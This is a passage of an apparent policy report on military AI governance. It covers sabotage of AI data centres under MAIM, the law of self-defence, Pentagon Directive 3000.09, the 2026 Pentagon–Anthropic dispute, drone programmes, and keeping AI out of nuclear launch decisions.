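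The attack is strong evidence that drones can disable large data centres, at least for a time, and that a government at war will try it. It is weak evidence for MAIM because Iran was retaliating and nobody has shown that anyone was training advanced AI at these sites. Amazon also has data centres on other continents, so customers could move their work if they had copies of their data elsewhere. Ordinary people felt the effects immediately, which would make such an attack harder to keep limited. Delaney suggests that governments which favour MAIM should have companies build AI data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to war.

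### Self-defence against a state that has broken no treaty

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept a right to act against an imminent attack. The usual test comes from US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. Striking a state that is years away from having a weapon does not meet this test, and building a weapon is in any case different from deciding to use it.

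A non-party has an even stronger legal position, because it breaks no promise if it trains a forbidden model on its own territory. The "protective actions" in MIRI's draft would therefore need another legal basis against that state. Even a breach of a treaty does not normally permit force, though the injured states can suspend their own obligations or impose sanctions.

The Security Council applied these rules in 1981, when it unanimously condemned the raid on Osirak as a clear violation of the Charter, with the United States voting in favour. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors had not found it in breach. The Council took no action over the 2007 raid in Syria, and few governments protested. In 2025 the United States told the Council that it had bombed Iran in collective self-defence with Israel, a claim many international lawyers rejected. The IAEA's board had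 found Iran in breach of its inspection duties just before the attacks, but that finding did not show that Iran was about to attack anyone. Because permanent members can veto a condemnation, the Council's later silence does not mean that it found the attacks lawful.

The law on sabotage by computer is less settled. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, classes Stuxnet as a use of force. It records disagreement about whether Stuxnet was serious enough to be an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to defend itself by force. Stealing files or slowing a training run might not count as force, though it could still violate the other state's sovereignty.

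Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger. If a government came close to building a system that would disarm all its rivals, many states would probably find the Charter's wording too narrow. But a rule that treats AI development as an attack would apply to everyone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything. China could use the rule to justify sabotaging them now.

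The Security Council is the safer legal route. It can act against any "threat to the peace", whether or not a state has broken a treaty, and it could order inspections or sanctions before it authorised force. Because of the veto, this route is realistic only against a smaller outsider that worries China, Russia and the United States alike. Any attack would also have to follow the law of war. If a data centre ran both a military model and a country's banking systems, the attacker would have to weigh the harm to everyone who depends on it.

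## How the United States plans for opponents without limits

The United States prepares for Chinese and Russian military AI mainly by building its own, and to a lesser extent by protecting its forces and networks, because bombing either country's weapons programme is a poor option. It opposes binding international rules but has had a national policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered a rewrite of that policy and blacklisted an AI company that refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

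### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, though many people believe it bans those that attack without human approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a commander can exercise the required judgment by studying the area and deciding to launch. The weapon may then choose and attack targets by itself.

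A Defense Department official adds to the confusion in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop". In the department's vocabulary, a person is "in the loop" only if they select each target or group of targets. A person "on the loop" watches the weapon and can stop it, and a person "out of the loop" does neither after launch. The directive allows all three, and the Congressional Research Service states that requiring human judgment does not mean requiring a human in the loop.

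Most of the Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is about procedure. It covers every stage from design to use, and both lethal and non-lethal force. Senior officials normally have to approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Developers must test it under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, but lawyers must still review the weapon. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits.

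Some autonomous weapons do not need senior approval, including supervised ones that defend a ship or base against sudden missile or drone attacks. A supersonic missile flying at 800 metres a second that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away arrives in about 31 seconds. A crew that took ten seconds to approve each shot would use about a third of that time approving the first. The directive also does not apply to cyber weapons, so an AI agent that breaks into enemy networks needs no approval under it.

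### The 2026 strategy and the order to rewrite the directive

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". It describes military AI as a race and tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than using AI that does not behave exactly as intended. It set up seven projects, with first demonstrations due by July. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help run battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (quoted in Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*). A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

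The strategy also set deadlines that affect AI companies. The department wants new models in use within 30 days of public release, and officials had until early July to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. The strategy presents foreign rivals mainly as competitors and as a source of ideas, since another project is meant to turn intelligence about foreign technology into American weapons. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more explicit about China and, as Grantland and colleagues note, makes countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies a priority.

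On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December, the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest published.

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports on a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego warning that a hurried rewrite of the policy could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Allies might then withdraw the right to use their bases or airspace, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. But a rewrite could also make the policy stricter. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the policy treat software that assigns targets to many drones as a weapon in its own right, which would have to go through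 the same reviews as other weapons.

Congress may limit how far the Pentagon can loosen the policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June, would write the review process into law and require fail-safe controls, records of why a weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee also urges the department in the draft to take full advantage of these weapons. The office that would have to test them faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

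Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The GAO published this in an October 2026 report on the projects, some of which are for recognising targets (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) adds that, according to the same audit, the AI oversight office is 70% understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI is unfinished.

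### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It reportedly used Anthropic's Claude more than any other advanced model, for work such as intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Reports also linked Claude to the American operation in January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using its model, and officials began to worry that the company might object to some uses.

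The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic accepted most military work but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". His objection was that today's models are too unreliable to run them.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could endanger military systems. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth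 also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results:

- San Francisco: on 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the wider ban. In late August Lin struck down one of the two designations, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions.
- Washington: on 8 April the federal appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

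The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Washington decision had undone Lin's order. That seems wrong, because Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported on the day of the decision that the government-wide ban was still blocked.

The appeals court majority in Washington found it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

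In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Under Lin's ruling, Anthropic can still sell to other agencies, and contractors can use Claude for their other work.

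### Would Anthropic's limits have helped an opponent?

Opponents' lack of limits is not a reason to lift the limit on domestic surveillance, though supporters of the Pentagon's position often argue that the United States cannot safely accept limits its opponents do not have. If Russia watches its own citizens without restraint, its army gains no advantage that the United States could offset by watching Americans. Foreign spies operate in the United States, but investigators can watch suspects without monitoring everyone else.

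The argument applies better to autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's limit probably hindered the military very little in 2026. In April the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use Claude, or any other leading model, inside an autonomous weapon. Small drones need software that is fast, cheap and light enough to run on board. Russia's V2U drone reportedly uses a free program, and an American manufacturer could use one too without Anthropic's permission. The Pentagon also had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors.

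Anthropic's limit could become a bigger problem for the military. Projects such as Agent Network may use large models to direct hundreds of drones at once, and a commander could not rely on a supplier that might forbid this halfway through a war. The government's lawyer made a similar point in court in May, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). CSIS recommends that the military own this kind of software, partly so that no chief executive can restrict it.

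These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, but weaker reasons for the blacklisting, which also deprived the Pentagon of Claude for uses that Anthropic had accepted. Those uses included cyber operations, and Anthropic's models are among the strongest at finding software flaws. The US government was worried about falling behind its rivals, yet it gave up a tool it was using in order to remove a limit on something it was not known to be doing. The Pentagon may have thought this worthwhile as a warning to other suppliers, but that reason concerns its authority over companies and would apply equally if Russia and China had strict limits of their own.

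### Building drones in large numbers

The American military has had more trouble producing autonomous weapons than getting permission to use them. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, for about $1 billion. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Some systems were unreliable or slow to manufacture, and the military struggled to find software that could control drones from different makers, but rules on human control were not among the reported problems.

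The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaced Replicator in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. According to CSIS, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group for 2027, 240 times as much. The request reflects the department's ambitions, but Congress decides how much it will receive.

A separate programme, Drone Dominance, is buying small attack drones, most of them steered by a pilot. It has about $1.1 billion for roughly 300,000 drones over two years. The first phase called for 30,000 by July 2026 at about $5,000 each, and later phases are supposed to bring the price down to $2,300. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so the whole purchase would probably last its army no more than six weeks.

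In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November gives the department until 31 December to discuss the new command's powers with Congress, until 7 January 2027 to send the president its choice of commander, and until 1 October 2027 to have a first version working. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on defence than the drones cost.

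This will be at least the fourth attempt in little more than three years to put someone in charge. Replicator and DAWG were two of the others, and Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems in the summer of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). CSIS thinks the basic problem is that each service builds its own control software and spends much of its effort connecting old equipment. It says the United States does not lack money, talent or factories. If CSIS is right, dropping limits on autonomy would do little to speed things up.

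### Defending against drones and hackers

The Pentagon plans to spend much less on stopping drones than on building them. Its 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. The comparison is rough, because some autonomous systems are interceptors and some air defences work against both drones and aircraft.

Hegseth set up a counter-drone task force in August 2025. In October 2026 he directed the military to move faster (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A spokesperson for the task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". A month later Hegseth issued a corrected version of the directive, which aims to shorten the lengthy approvals for buying anti-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).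 These orders suggest that buying was still too slow more than a year after the task force began work.

Cheap interceptors like those Ukraine uses should be a higher priority, because American attack drones cannot stop an enemy drone already in the air. The United States can also use autonomy freely in interceptors under its present rules, because they target incoming drones rather than people, and the directive exempts many supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

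The military's cyber defence organisation is larger and older. Its Cyber Mission Force began with 133 teams, of which 68 protect military networks, and is growing to 147. The department requested about $15 billion for all its cyber activities in 2026, including attacks on foreign networks. But most of the hospitals, power companies and small suppliers that an enemy might attack are outside the military's networks.

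### Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons

American policy is strictest about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the government committed to keeping a person involved in every step critical to a president's decision to use them. In December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken this principle. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

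In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Grantland and colleagues describe this as a deal to prohibit AI control of autonomous weapons, but it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it was only a statement, with no inspections. A year later the United States voted against a UN resolution that urged nuclear powers to keep such control (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), although the request matched its own policy.

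An automatic launch would be dangerous even if the warning system were very accurate. Suppose the system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms are real. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and correctly reported a false alarm. A program could follow the same reasoning only if its designers had foreseen the case.

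The United States loses very little by requiring a human decision to launch nuclear weapons, whatever its opponents do. American missile submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so a president does not need to launch within minutes to be able to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to order a counterattack if its leaders were killed, though officers in a bunker reportedly still had to approve the launch. If Russia made that system fully automatic, the United States would face a greater risk of accidental war, and copying the system would only increase that risk.

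### Britain's more cautious policy

Britain has nuclear weapons and a hostile relationship with Russia, but accepts more restraint than the United States. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, allows AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any that identify, select and attack targets. The government has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. It also endorsed the A Coruña declaration.

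Despite these commitments, Britain announced in June 2025 that it would invest more than £4 billion in autonomous systems and nearly £1 billion in laser weapons that can shoot down drones.

The two policies may differ less in practice than they seem to. Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement is as vague as the American "appropriate levels" of judgment, and a British commander might satisfy it by setting the area and duration of an attack. Britain also expects to fight beside American forces, so it takes less risk in giving up a weapon that its main ally is building. The British example is therefore good evidence that a state can combine limits with a serious drone programme, but weaker evidence of what would happen if the United States gave up the same weapons.

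### What unilateral limits cost, and what they prevent

Those who want fewer limits fear that rivals will learn faster. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every attack. But in the same paper, CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing its target, although Russia has come closest. There is even less evidence about China. Grantland and colleagues cite a Brookings Institution report saying that outsiders cannot assess with high confidence how mature China's autonomous weapons are, and none has been used in combat.

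Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further. They expect China to cheat on any AI agreement while American companies obey it, and conclude that the United States must go "as quickly as possible". (They disclose that Claude wrote most of one section of their article.) Their main historical examples are German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. Like the Soviet germ weapons programme, these examples show that opponents cheat, but not that the honest side would have done better by dropping its own limits. In the 1930s Britain and France lacked aircraft, tanks and the will to enforce the treaty, and they could have had all three without breaking it themselves.

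Jamming is a stronger argument against requiring human approval of every target, because it can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. If a piloted drone reaches its target 30% of the time and an autonomous one 64%, an army that requires approval needs more than twice as many drones for the same number of hits. CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. But a person can still choose the target of a drone that navigates or steers itself, so an army that requires human approval can still get much of that improvement.

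The United States has given up weapons before while an opponent kept them. It ended its germ weapons programme in 1969 and suffered no known military loss, although the Soviet Union continued its own. In the Pacific war it did not use gas against dug-in Japanese troops. More Americans may have died as a result, but the United States still won. In both cases it had other powerful weapons, and the germ weapons decision was never tested in a major war. Other weapons may be less able to replace autonomous drones where jamming is heavy.

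The strongest evidence that hasty automation causes accidents comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British Tornado jet and later an American F/A-18 for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen in total. A crew approved the shot at the Tornado after about a minute, so human approval did not prevent the mistake. Investigators found faults in how the software classified aircraft and in how the army had trained crews to rely on it. Realistic testing and better training, which Directive 3000.09 now requires, would have been more useful than an extra approval step.

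Testing also delays a weapon, and a little arithmetic shows when the delay is worth it. Let w be the chance of war each year, t the delay in years, and g the amount by which the weapon raises the chance of winning. The delay costs w × t × g. Let f be the chance that tests would find a serious flaw, h the amount by which that flaw would lower the chance of winning, and T the number of years it would otherwise go unnoticed. Skipping the tests costs w × T × f × h. The risk of war appears on both sides and cancels out, so testing is worthwhile if

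T × f × h > t × g

Suppose testing takes six months, the weapon adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning, and there is a 20% chance of a flaw that would subtract 10 points. If the flaw would go unnoticed for three years, the left side is 6 and the right side is 2.5, so the army should test. If the flaw would be noticed after one year, the left side falls to 2, so the army should field the weapon at once.

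A dangerous world is not in itself a good reason to skip tests. An army already at war has a stronger reason, because the danger it faces is immediate and combat exposes flaws within weeks, so Ukraine can reasonably send a half-tested drone to the front. The United States is not fighting China, and a flaw in a stored weapon could go unnoticed until the first day of a war, when thousands of copies would fail in the same way.

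The Pentagon could also set different limits for different targets. It could let autonomous weapons attack radars, missile launchers and drones, where jamming and speed make human approval hardest to obtain and a mistake is less likely to kill a civilian. It could still require a person to approve attacks on people, or on vehicles that civilians also use. This would give up some military advantage against infantry, but a soldier on foot is much slower than a missile, so an operator with a working link usually has time to check the target.
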